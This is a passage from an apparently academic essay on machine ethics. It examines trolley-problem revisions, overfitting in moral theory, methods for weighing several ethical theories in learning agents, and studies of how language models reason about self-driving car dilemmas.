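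This reply lets developers apply the distinction between means and side effects by asking whether each rule they install would still achieve its purpose if the people it endangers were absent. A rule of swerving onto the pavement passes, since it works even better when nobody is there. So does a rule of stopping a runaway vehicle by ramming a parked car with someone inside, because an empty car would stop it just as well. A rule of driving through a small group of people to slow down before reaching a larger one fails, because the vehicle would not slow down if the small group were absent. This test has the same defects as the program's test, and developers still have to decide whether the rules that pass endanger people too much.

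Judging the designers works less well when nobody chose the manoeuvre. A system trained to minimise deaths may learn to slow itself down by hitting people. Its developers neither intended nor foresaw this, so their fault is closer to negligence than to using someone as a means. They could guard against such behaviour with a rule that protects potential victims whatever the machine's goal, such as "never steer at anyone who is not already in danger", but that rule would also forbid turning the trolley in Switch.

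Moving the judgment from the machine to its designers can also change what is permissible. A driver may be entitled to refuse to sacrifice himself for five strangers, but a regulator who sets the rules for every vehicle has to treat all citizens as equally important, and may not be entitled to give each passenger the same privilege. The designers also cannot leave the choice open, as Thomson does for the bystander, because they have to decide whether the vehicle will turn or go straight on.

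## Are revisions made to fit test cases principled or ad hoc?

Thomson's account of redirected threats matches the usual trolley verdicts because she built it to match them. Much of moral philosophy proceeds this way. Someone proposes a principle, someone else describes a case in which it gives an unwelcome verdict, its defenders add a clause, and a new case defeats the clause. The clause may pick out something that mattered all along, or it may be ad hoc, supported only by the fact that it yields the wanted verdict in that one case. A programmer needs to know which, because a program will keep applying the clause in emergencies that nobody had in mind when writing it.

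### From Foot to Thomson to Kamm

Thomson restated Foot's explanation of the tram driver and the surgeon as two claims. Killing one person is worse than letting five die, so the surgeon must not operate. Killing five is worse than killing one, so the driver may turn the tram.

The bystander in Switch is a counterexample to the first claim, since he kills one person when he could have let five die. Thomson then tested the second claim with a version of Transplant in which the five patients need organs because the surgeon carelessly gave them a harmful drug. If they die, the surgeon will have killed five people, whereas operating would reduce the number to one. It still seems plain that the surgeon must not operate. Foot's defenders can repair the claim by limiting it to killings that the agent would commit here and now. The driver chooses between two such killings, but the surgeon has already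 poisoned the five. Thomson did not object to the repair but asked why the present tense should matter so much.

Loop then defeated the suggestion that the surgeon's fault lies in using somebody, and Thomson moved on to redirected threats.

In a 2008 article, *Turning the Trolley*, Thomson withdrew the verdict on Switch. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, sets out the argument, which gives the bystander a third option. He can send the trolley to the right, where it will kill a workman, send it to the left, where it will kill him, or let it kill the five. Thomson held that someone who wants to do a good deed may not impose the sacrifice it requires on another person if he can make it himself. So the bystander may not turn the trolley to the right. He isn't morally required to give up his own life either, so he may let the five die. Simkulet (2013), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*,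 explains that on this view it would be indecent to force on the workman a sacrifice that the bystander was unwilling to make. Thomson concluded that the bystander in Switch, who has no left-hand track, may not turn the trolley either. Switch was then no longer a counterexample to Foot's original explanation.

If Thomson was right in 2008, philosophers had spent more than twenty years fitting theories to a mistake. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that her 2008 view is the mistaken one. Her step from three options to two looks weak, because a bystander who would gladly have taken the left-hand track is not asking the workman to make a sacrifice he would refuse to make himself.

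Kamm thinks Foot's proposal permits both too much and too little. Suppose the driver could stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge into its path. The driver would be killing one person instead of five, but toppling the man seems as wrong as operating in Transplant. Now suppose the trolley throws the driver clear and he lands beside a switch. If he does nothing, he will at that moment only be letting the five die, but Kamm thinks he may still turn the trolley.

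To allow for this, Kamm considers a small amendment under which an agent may kill to avoid becoming the killer of others, but not merely to keep them from dying. The amendment permits the thrown driver to act, but it also once again permits the surgeon who poisoned his patients to operate, since he will otherwise become their killer. Excluding him requires a further clause, so Kamm argues that a solution must also explain why people may cause a death in some ways but not in others.

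### Moral overfitting

Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that moral theories can overfit, as statistical models can. A curve complicated enough to pass through every point on a graph follows the errors in the data as well as the pattern, so it predicts new points badly. Powers distinguishes moral laws, which make acts right or wrong and hold without exception, from moral models, which predict the correct verdict from a description of a case. A model can be useful even if it is simplified or partly false, as many models in biology are.

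Powers's main example is Kant, who held that we must treat humanity, in every person, always as an end, and who also accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers does not claim to describe how Kant reasoned. But anyone who wanted the principle to approve of the marriages they saw around them would have to add a clause about husbands, and the result would have four faults:

1. The clause is ad hoc. When it is easy to add clauses, a theory earns little credit for fitting the verdicts.
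2. The theory can fit anything, so it tells us little. It suggests that a fact about a case explains the verdict when there may be no such connection.
3. It predicts badly. The clause about husbands would go on to approve of unequal pay and an unequal share in public life.
4. It cannot expose bad data. A more rigid theory would have clashed with the approval of unequal marriage, and the clash might have made somebody question the approval.

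Powers thinks the literature on trolleys runs the same risk. The index of one of Kamm's books lists 25 cases under "trolley problem", many with variations. When a case conflicts with a principle, philosophers usually revise the principle, and they have no established way to ask whether the principle should have to fit that case.

Scientists' remedies for overfitting are hard to apply in ethics. Scientists often hold back part of their data to test the finished model, but ethicists may not have enough trustworthy verdicts to set any aside. Ethicists can prefer the simpler of two models only if the models are equally good in every other respect. They also can't rely on what most models predict when the right answer is in dispute. Advising them to fit their theories only to correct verdicts doesn't help, because it doesn't tell them which verdicts are correct.

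Powers therefore proposes that philosophers give priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of evaluation. "Harm one person to save many" generates both Switch and Footbridge. It is less clear that it generates Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the trolley, if turned, will hit a person whose body stops the tractor. If a model gives a strange answer to this case, the case may be a poor test.

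The proposal is sensible but imprecise. The Tractor Case is also a choice about harming one person to save five, so whether the rule generates it depends on how much detail the rule leaves open. Powers gives no guideline for when a rule is too complex, and accepts that some odd cases may matter for other reasons. Unlike a philosopher, who can decline to answer a bizarre case, a vehicle that meets one will do something, so its developers need a default for situations the model was not meant to cover.

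### Four features and 65,536 rules

A perfect fit to the test cases can mean little when there are many possible rules to choose from. Suppose a rule can depend on four yes-or-no features of a case: whether the act redirects an existing threat, whether the rescue needs the victim's body, whether the victim was already in danger, and whether the agent would otherwise be killing people rather than letting them die. These features give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of case. A rule marks each kind as permitted or forbidden, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

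Suppose everyone agrees about ten of the 16 kinds of case. A rule that fits all ten can permit or forbid the act in each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. For each of those six kinds, 32 of the rules permit the act and 32 forbid it, so fit alone gives no guidance about them.

Adding a fifth feature, such as the presence of a tractor, raises the number of kinds of case to 32. If only ten of them have settled verdicts, more than four million rules fit those verdicts.

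Restricting the number of features has the opposite effect. If coin tosses decided the ten verdicts, they could produce 1,024 different patterns. The table gives the greatest possible chance that at least one available rule would fit the result, whichever ten kinds have settled verdicts. Rules that agree about all ten kinds fit the same pattern, so the 942 rules with at most three features fit no more than 700 patterns.

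| Features a rule may use | Possible rules | Greatest chance of fitting ten random verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| At most one | 10 | 1% |
| At most two | 70 | 7% |
| At most three | 942 | 68% |
| All four | 65,536 | 100% |

A rule with one feature is unlikely to fit all ten verdicts by luck, but some rule with four features will always fit them, so finding one teaches us nothing. This calculation assumes that somebody fixed the list of features beforehand. A philosopher who may invent a feature after seeing the verdicts can always find one that separates the permitted cases from the forbidden ones, so a short rule is impressive only if there is some other reason to think its feature matters.

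### How far to trust the verdicts

So far the ten verdicts have all been correct. In *Why Health Is Not Special*, Hanson (2002) considers what to do when some may be wrong. He compares the search for moral principles to fitting a curve, with our intuitions about cases as the data points. The more error we expect in the intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer, because large errors make it harder to tell a real bend in the curve from noise.

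Suppose a simple rule agrees with eight of ten verdicts, and adding a clause makes it agree with all ten. Suppose also that before seeing the verdicts we thought the simple rule 20 times as likely to be true as the longer one. If each verdict has an independent chance e of being mistaken, the verdicts favour the longer rule by a factor of ((1 − e)/e)².

| Chance that a verdict is mistaken | Factor in favour of the longer rule | Better supported overall |
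|---|---|---|
| 5% | 361 | Longer rule |
| 10% | 81 | Longer rule |
| 20% | 16 | Simple rule |
| 30% | 5.4 | Simple rule |

The figure of 20 is invented, and nobody knows how to measure such a quantity in ethics. A different figure would change the point at which the simple rule becomes preferable, but larger errors would still favour the simple rule. The assumption of independence matters more. If all ten verdicts come from the same prejudice, a simple principle that fits them may only describe that prejudice.

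Hanson names two widely accepted signs that an intuition is unreliable: it arose from accidental historical circumstances, or it secretly favours the person who has it or that person's group. Hanson finds both signs in common intuitions about health care and suggests extending principles from less suspect areas of life to health care. This could, but need not, lead all the way to utilitarianism.

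In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) argues that intuitions about Footbridge are suspect for another reason. People need experience of a representative range of cases to learn good intuitions. They learn from ordinary experience that violence against innocent people has bad consequences, and they come to recoil from the violence itself. But in Footbridge, an act of violence has, by stipulation, the best consequences available. Greene compares our reaction to that of a rat that has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after it has eaten its fill.

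Greene values trolley cases as tools for studying the mind but not as guides to what is right. Consequentialism is the most vulnerable to them because it is so precise. A critic can always invent a world in which some horrible act maximises happiness, whereas a Kantian or a virtue ethicist facing a similar objection can look for a more sophisticated reading of their theory.

This is a good reason to give Footbridge less weight, but it does not show that pushing the man is right. People might have learned their reaction from ordinary violence and still be responding to something other than consequences, such as a right not to be used. Greene claims only that such intuitions are wrong too often for us to rely on them. Part of his explanation is also open to challenge. He thinks people react partly to direct physical force, but Kamm judges that toppling the man by pressing a button is just as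 impermissible.

Fried (2012), in *What Does Matter*, points to other ways in which trolley cases are unusual. The agents are individuals who know exactly what will happen, their victims are identifiable people close by, and the decision arises only once. By contrast, developers of software for a fleet of vehicles work for an institution, cannot be certain of the outcomes, do not know who the victims will be, and write rules that will apply to thousands of emergencies. A clause that fits every trolley case has therefore been tested on almost none of the decisions the software will make.

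### In defence of fanciful cases

Defenders of the usual method, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium, reply that it already allows for unreliable judgments. We compare our principles with our judgments about cases and revise whichever we find less credible, until the two fit together. Rawls expected some judgments to be distorted, and thought people might well give one up if they could explain what had gone wrong with it. A counterexample therefore doesn't automatically defeat a principle. Thomson's retraction is an example of revising a judgment about a case to fit a principle, in this instance one about who should bear the burden of good deeds.

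Kauppinen explains in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that the cases have to be odd for two reasons. Every credible theory gives plausible verdicts about ordinary life, so only unusual cases can distinguish between the theories. Testing whether a particular feature matters also requires two cases that differ in that feature and in as little else as possible, and such pairs are rare in real life. Kamm makes the same point by comparing the cases to scientific experiments.

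It is less clear that philosophers can judge such cases reliably. Kauppinen discusses two experiments in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers Switch and Footbridge in different orders and asked how bad each act was. In the second, they encouraged the philosophers to reflect carefully and made them wait 15 seconds before each answer.

| Philosophers who rated turning and pushing as equally bad | Saw Switch first | Saw Footbridge first |
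|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 54% | 73% |
| Second experiment, with reflection | 23% | 39% |

The order of two cases is no reason to change one's mind about either, so these differences suggest that many of the answers were unstable. Kauppinen replies that the surveys took the cases out of their usual setting. Philosophers normally compare a case with several variants and have a particular question in mind, which keeps any one consideration from standing out too much. They also know that some intuitions are weak and can give them less weight. Jeff McMahan, for example, thinks a pedestrian may kill a careful driver who is about to run them over in a freak accident. His theory supports this verdict, but he does not count this in its favour because most people have only weak or doubtful intuitions about the case. When philosophers do rely on a bad intuition, their colleagues are quick to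 criticise it.

This reply is plausible for weak intuitions, but existing experiments do not test its central claim that order would matter less in normal philosophical work. Criticism from colleagues also cannot correct a mistake that the whole profession shares, which is what worried Powers about Kant. Kauppinen adds that philosophers defer to specialists such as Kamm, which may improve the average verdict but makes the verdicts less independent. A philosopher who accepts a verdict because Kamm accepts it adds little evidence for it.

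Susan Wolf objected that Parfit should have relied on intuitions about particular cases instead of on general principles, while Allen Wood made the opposite objection. Simon Kirchin partly endorsed both. Parfit replied that the two objections cannot both be justified, and that we ought to use both intuitions about cases and general principles when we think about morality.

Wood also thinks that trolley cases push people towards consequentialism, because they leave out the rights and entitlements that people have in real situations and focus attention on how many people survive. Parfit disagrees, because most people who appeal to such cases, including Foot, Thomson and Kamm, use them to argue against consequentialism.

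Parfit is right that a theory needs both cases and principles, but that does not tell us which cases deserve a new clause. Someone who agreed with him could still follow Powers and ignore the tractors. He also does not fully answer Wood, because a case can omit people's entitlements and still yield a verdict that consequentialists dislike. A better answer to Wood is that philosophers can put the entitlements back in, as Thomson did with the picnicker whom the mayor had promised safety.

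### Rewriting theories as forms of consequentialism

Consequentialists can avoid an unwelcome verdict especially easily, by changing what counts as a good outcome. Philosophers call this consequentialising. Suppose that each death counts as a loss of 1, and that killing someone as a means counts as a further loss of 5. Pushing the man in Footbridge is then a loss of 6 and letting the five die is a loss of 5, so a theory that minimises the total loss forbids the push. Turning the trolley in Switch is a loss of only 1, so the theory still permits it. If there were seven people on the track in Footbridge, the theory would permit the push, but a consequentialist could prevent that by raising the 5. They could also forbid pushing one man to stop two other people from each pushing someone, by having every agent count their own killings as worse than other people's.

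Portmore defends revising consequentialism to fit test cases. Consequentialism is appealing partly because it seems odd for morality to forbid us from bringing about the outcome we have most reason to want. Portmore keeps this idea but lets each agent rank outcomes by their own reasons. A surgeon may then rank a world in which five patients die above one in which he has killed somebody to save them. On this theory, everyone should still bring about the best available outcome by their own ranking, but the verdicts stay close to common sense.

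The philosopher Campbell Brown has shown that this strategy has limits if "consequentialism" is to keep a definite meaning. On his definition, all agents must share one ranking of outcomes, which excludes theories like Portmore's that give every agent a different ranking. At least one option must always be right, which excludes a code that sometimes forbids every option. The verdicts must also fit the same ranking whatever options are available. Limited aggregation fails this condition because it ranks saving two legs above saving five fingers when a life is also at stake, but below it when no life is, and no single ranking can do both.

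Consequentialising is useful to programmers, who can build a prohibition into an existing optimiser by adding a penalty for breaking it. But rewriting a theory this way gives no new reason to believe it. The extra loss of 5 for killing someone as a means was chosen to match the verdict on Footbridge, so getting Footbridge right is no evidence for it. The case with seven people on the track is a better test, because the choice of 5 also determines the verdict there, whether or not anyone had that case in mind.

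### Revising a model of public opinion

Psychologists can test their revisions on fresh data more easily than ethicists can. The Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, collected about forty million decisions. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit whoever was on one side of the road or the other. Their basic model gives each character a value, adds up the values on each side, and predicts that people will spare the side with the higher total. They estimated the values from 80% of the decisions and tested the predictions on the remaining 20%.

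| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| People and animals have different values | 63.0% |
| Each kind of character has its own value | 73.2% |
| As above, with penalties for crossing illegally and for needing the car to swerve | 76.3% |
| As above, with six types of dilemma | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The neural network was hard to interpret, but it gave an estimate of how predictable the decisions were. Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where it predicted decisions much better than their own model. In one, a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat legally. About 78% of people spared the woman, but the model predicted 41% because its penalties outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. The researchers added a clause for dilemmas that set humans against animals, and similar clauses for differences such as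 age and number, which closed most of the gap with the network. The model still made mistakes, for example when all the humans were criminals, whom people were less inclined to favour over animals. The researchers planned a clause for that too.

The procedure resembles the sequence from Foot to Kamm, except that the researchers could check their clauses against about 2.5 million decisions not used to estimate the values. A clause that captured only noise would not have improved predictions of those decisions. The researchers also had far more data than any philosopher. The network outperformed the simpler models only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions, which suggests that a few dozen trolley cases cannot support a very detailed theory.

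However, the decisions that the researchers held back were also opinions, and an ethicist who checks a prediction usually has only another judgment to compare it with. If most respondents share a mistake, it appears in both parts of the data, and a model that repeats it will score well. If someone had surveyed Kant's neighbours about marriage, a model with a clause about the superiority of husbands would probably have predicted the held-back answers very accurately and still been wrong about marriage. Similarly, the clause about criminals may predict that people will value them less, but it gives a vehicle no reason to do so.

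Testing on new opinions can still help ethicists by undermining a clause whose only support is that it fits people's intuitions. If the clause fails to predict their intuitions about the next ten cases, it loses that support.

### Telling a principled revision from an ad hoc one

The arguments above suggest some tests for a revision:

- **Independent support.** Would there be a reason to accept the clause if nobody had thought of the case that prompted it?
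- **Success on new cases.** Does it give credible verdicts in cases that its author did not use? A developer can arrange a fair trial by fixing the clause first and then collecting cases and verdicts from people who have not seen it.
- **Few free parameters.** Could its author have obtained the opposite verdict by changing a number or redescribing the case?

Passing all of these tests doesn't show that a clause is true, because the verdicts on the new cases might be mistaken in the same way as the verdicts on the old ones, but there is very little reason to accept a clause that fails them all.

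Rule consequentialists had good reason to stop judging moral codes by what would happen if everyone accepted them. Every real society contains people who reject its rules, and a moral code should cover how to deal with them, whatever one thinks about pacifism. Hooker's figure of 90% acceptance has much weaker support, since 85% or 95% would serve the same purpose. Ridge's average and Smith's optimum avoid choosing a fixed rate, but Podgorski's devices defeat them too. Developers can measure the rate for a fleet of vehicles rather than choose it.

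Limited aggregation does worse. It has an independent reason to ignore trivial claims when lives are at stake, since nobody could decently put an umbrella ahead of a stranger's life. But the threshold t is a free parameter, and in the brake-failure case a developer can get either verdict by setting it just above or just below one third. The view also did badly on new cases when Horton combined several choices into one. To reply, its defenders would need the extra clause about near matches, which seems to have no purpose except to deal with such combinations.

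The doctrine of double effect has a better record than its critics sometimes allow. Kauppinen notes that Thomas Aquinas introduced it to explain why killing in self-defence can be permissible, centuries before the trolley problem, so its verdicts on Switch and Footbridge were successes on new cases. Those cases were not new to Thomson's account of redirected threats, which gives the same verdicts. The doctrine has failed on other cases, including Foot's hospital gas. In a case from Kamm, a driver could stop the trolley by setting off a bomb, but a piece of the bomb would kill a bystander. The death would be a side effect, but Kamm thinks it is impermissible for the driver to cause it. The doctrine contains no number to adjust, but changing the description of the harm can change its verdict. A programmer who records "hit" and "dead" as separate facts can turn the death from a means into a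 side effect. The doctrine of triple effect has less support than the original unless its defenders can give a reason for it that does not depend on Loop.

Some of Parfit's revisions are easier to defend as principled than others. Removing maxims from Kant's formula is well motivated, because whether it is wrong to save a drowning child should not depend on the rescuer's general policy. That revision also has no number that could be adjusted to fit the cases, and the revised formula suits machines. Letting numbers count, contrary to Scanlon, has independent support as well because, as Parfit says, most people already believe that it matters how many people bear a burden. Parfit also lets people object that things would go worse, but only in special cases such as the choice of energy policy. This clause is harder to defend, because those are the cases in which Scanlon's original test gives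 the wrong answer, and Parfit would need to explain what else makes them special. Parfit's reply to Nebel about Indifference World also follows the familiar pattern of a fix followed by a new counterexample, since Nebel answered it with another strange world.

These differences affect how much weight to give Parfit's claim that Kantianism, contractualism and rule consequentialism converge. Parfit revised two of the theories before comparing them with the third, so their agreement is less striking than it would be if their proponents had arrived at the same principles separately. How much weight it deserves depends on whether each revision would have seemed right to someone with no interest in making the theories agree.

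## Learning systems: weighing several theories and testing what models do

A developer who doubts that the theories converge can install several of them, give each a credence (a degree of confidence that the theory is right) and let them all influence the decision. Weighing the theories always produces a ranking of the options, however much they disagree, whereas requiring a principle to pass all three of Parfit's tests sometimes left the vehicle without an instruction.

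An earlier idea was to store several theories and switch between them. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, put utilitarianism, egoism, divine command theory and Kantianism into a common file format, so that a machine can reason with the one its owner prefers. In their trolley case, the machine turns the train towards a lone worker under utilitarianism or egoism, but not under divine command theory or Kantianism. The decision therefore depends on which theory the owner chooses, and also on how the programmer interprets it. Their Kantian entry forbids turning the train because this would treat the worker as a mere means, although the rescue would work just as well if the worker were absent.

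### Adding up the verdicts

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, brought the weighing of theories into reinforcement learning. Each theory t gives every action a score, Wₜ(a), for how choiceworthy it is. The simplest method multiplies the scores by the credences c(t) and adds them up:

score(a) = Σₜ c(t) × Wₜ(a)

In the brake-failure case, a consequentialist theory might score each option by expected deaths, and a contractualist theory might score it by the greatest risk it imposes on any individual.

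| | Stay on course | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist score | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Contractualist score | −0.3 | −0.9 |

The theories favor different options, each by a margin of 0.6, so the vehicle follows whichever theory has more than half the credence. But nothing justifies treating one expected death as equal to one unit of complaint. If we multiply the contractualist scores by ten, contractualism still ranks the options the same, but the vehicle swerves only if the credence in consequentialism is above 10/11, or about 91%. The main objection to weighing theories is that they have no common scale, so the choice of units can decide the result.

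Absolute prohibitions make the problem worse. Suppose a third theory assigns −1,000 to swerving at a pedestrian and 0 to staying on course. If the developer has 1% credence in this theory and 99% in consequentialism, the theory subtracts 10 from the score for swerving, while consequentialism gives swerving an advantage of only 0.594. The vehicle stays on course because of a theory that its developer almost completely rejects. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism.

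### Letting the theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman propose a principle they call "proportional say", which holds that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. They tested two ways of applying it in trolley gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which a trolley advances one square at a time. The agent can stand on a switch to divert the trolley or push a large man in front of it, and in one version it has to lie to a guard before it can reach the man. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than diverting.

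The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a sub-agent with a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence. Because the sub-agents learn to vote tactically, each spends its whole budget on its favourite action, and the theory with more credence wins whether the trolley threatens two people or a large crowd. The number of people at risk began to affect the result when the agent faced two trolleys in a row, since a sub-agent could then save votes for a second emergency that might be more serious.

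Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one gridworld, the agent could push the man, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. With five people in that group, the scores are:

| | Push one | Divert towards two | Let five be hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum with equal credences | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

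Diverting the trolley is a sensible compromise because it is tolerable under both theories. Nash voting almost never selected it, because it was not the top-ranked option under either one.

The second method, variance voting, involves no tactics. It rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same variance, weights them by credence and adds them up. This method found the compromise and responded to the stakes. It can do so only because Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent might encounter. If they rescaled the scores separately for each choice, then whenever there were just two options, the gap between them would be the same size under every theory, and the theory with more credence would always win. A vehicle using this method therefore needs information about other emergencies to work out how much is at stake in the present one under each theory.

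Ecoffet and Lehman exposed a different fault in variance voting by adding a "doomsday" button that both theories rank last. Doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. If we apply the method to a single decision with five people on the main track and one on the side track, diverting the trolley requires a credence in utilitarianism of just over 50% without the button and about 89% with it. The button makes the utilitarian scores vary so much that the difference between one death and five counts for almost nothing. Deleting the button solves this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to generalise that solution. The problem could easily arise on a road, because a planner that generates thousands of manoeuvres will generate some catastrophic ones.

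No voting rule can avoid every fault of this kind. Arrow's theorem, from social choice theory, implies that if a deterministic voting rule always respects unanimous preferences and is never affected by irrelevant options, it must let a single voter decide everything. Ecoffet and Lehman accept that different methods may suit different tasks. They also mention another reply to the objection about scale, which is that a common scale may be hard but not impossible to find. Researchers could ask experts what an agent should do when it is unsure which theory is right, and infer the scale from their answers. This scale would be fitted to the experts' judgments about cases, so it could inherit their mistakes, as an overfitted moral theory can.

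Ecoffet and Lehman suggest basing the credences on the designer's own beliefs or on a survey of the people affected. A survey only measures opinion, so it is better suited to reaching a fair political compromise than to finding the right answer.

### Changing the credences to suit the situation

Survey respondents usually judge simplified emergencies with certain outcomes. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a machine should adjust the credences derived from these surveys when it faces a real emergency. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot has time to save only one of two rooms. One contains insulin that dozens of diabetics will need if the blockade continues, and the other contains an unconscious patient.

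The robot's utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but relies on a hurried prediction that the blockade will last. Its deontological rule, to help anyone in immediate danger, doesn't require that prediction. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism for the left room only. In one of their two methods, they multiply it by a reliability of 0.1 and then rescale the credences to add up to 1. This changes the credences for that room from 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology to 0.13 and 0.87.

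| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
| Deontological score | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, original credences | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted credences | 0.13 | 1.2 |

The robot saves the patient, but the third row shows that it would have done so without the adjustment, because the deontological score is 3. If that score were 1, the right room would get 0.4, and the adjustment would change the robot's choice. So the method still has the problem of scale.

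It also allows the robot to reject an option that every theory prefers, which most theorists would consider a defect. In Szabo and Modgil's second example, the robot gives some credence to two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows rules in familiar cases and calculates consequences in unfamiliar ones.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Act-utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarian score | 4 | 3 |
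| Adjusted credence in act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted credence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, but the robot goes to the right one. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods, and they defend it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups. The best-known example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Men had the higher admission rate overall, even though women did better department by department, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

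The comparison with Berkeley offers little support, because the usual lesson from that case is that the combined figure was misleading. The robot's choice also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, the left room still scores higher on that theory by the same amount, but the weighted sums become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. Subtracting a constant would not change the choice if each theory had the same credence for every action.

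It would be simpler to put the doubt into the prediction. If the blockade might end soon, a utilitarian calculation would already discount the value of the insulin. This works only if the robot can estimate how unreliable its prediction is, and a small machine with little time may not be able to, so a crude reduction in credence could still be a useful safeguard. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences this way or that machines should. They also acknowledge that representing a theory as a list of scores leaves out its reasons. That is a serious loss for contractualism, which is supposed to give the injured person a justification.

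### Ranking norms instead

A programmer who ranks moral considerations strictly doesn't have to decide how much of one outweighs another. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether learning agents can follow such rankings in 98 gridworld problems. An agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal square, and loses one point for each step and 100 if it gets hurt. Trolleys threaten people, animals or robots, and the agent can pull levers or push characters. A separate program tracks which moral norms the agent violates.

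Each norm gives the agent's behaviour a score between 0 and 1. The overall score is a weighted average, with weights so steep that a small improvement on a higher norm counts for more than perfect compliance with every norm below it. In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes that person onto the track. One norm forbids harming people by pushing them and the other requires minimising deaths. The higher norm has a weight of 200 and the lower a weight of 1, which gives these overall scores:

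| | Do nothing | Pull the lever | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Score if not pushing ranks first | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.004 |
| Score if fewest deaths ranks first | 0.005 | 0.403 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, an agent that lets five people die gets a nearly perfect score. The ranking also handles risk badly. An agent with more than a 0.5% chance of pushing somebody scores worse than one that is certain to let all five die, even if the first agent saves everybody.

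Rosen and colleagues compared a random agent with four trained ones. One learned only from the points for the task, and another learned from those points minus a penalty for violating norms. The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, used "safe" learning methods that try to earn as many points as possible while keeping violations below a limit. Across 14 combinations of a ranking and a scenario, the agent with the penalty always scored highest. Three of the results show how much the others varied:

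| Agent | Standard switch, fewest harmed first | Complex switching problem, fewest harmed first | Push, switch or self-sacrifice, no direct harm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.297 | 0.051 | 0.955 |
| Task points only | 0.037 | 0.042 | 0.192 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.625 |
| CPO | 0.890 | 0.470 | 0.849 |
| Task points minus penalty | 0.935 | 0.786 | 0.996 |

PPO-Lagrangian did worse than the random agent in 13 of the 14 combinations, so calling a learning method "safe" guarantees very little. The random agent's 0.955 probably results from the ranking, since an agent that moves at random seldom pushes anyone. When the norms also covered harm to the agent itself, CPO and the agent with the penalty protected people even when that meant harm to themselves, while the agent that learned only from points tended to protect itself.

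The penalty and the final score came from the same list of norms, so the penalty's success is less impressive than it looks. The experiment usefully shows that an agent can learn norms that somebody has written down and ranked, but it provides no evidence for one ranking over another. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent a tragic dilemma in which two norms are equally strong.

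### Language models before and after they answer

Large language models acquire their moral habits from training data and human feedback, not from an explicit list of theories and credences, so researchers have to infer from a model's answers how it reasons. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 cases in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. The groups had one to five people and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and most answered each case five times.

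The researchers read about 100 answers and identified 16 rationales, classifying eight as consequentialist and eight as deontological. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the remaining answers, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human readers on a sample. The models reasoned before choosing in one condition and explained their choice afterwards in the other.

| Average across models | Reasoning before the choice | Explanation after the choice |
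|---|---|---|
| Balance of rationales, from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist) | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| The same, for cases about age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| The same, for cases about gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Preference for saving the larger group, from 0 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Samway and colleagues describe the models' reasoning before a choice as mainly deontological, but on average it was almost evenly balanced between deontological and consequentialist reasoning. The explanations given after the choice shift more clearly towards consequentialism. The models gave more consequentialist reasons in the condition where they saved fewer people, which is possible because only one of the eight consequentialist rationales is about the number of lives. Others are about how long people have left to live, what they will contribute to society and whether they are strong, so a model can give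 a consequentialist explanation for saving one doctor instead of five criminals.

The classification is debatable in other ways. It counts saving the vulnerable as deontological, although prioritarians, who are usually consequentialists, would often favor it too. It also counts "egalitarianism" as deontological, yet models that appealed to it more often were more likely to save the larger group. The scheme has no category for the strongest individual complaint, so reasoning like Scanlon's would be put under another heading.

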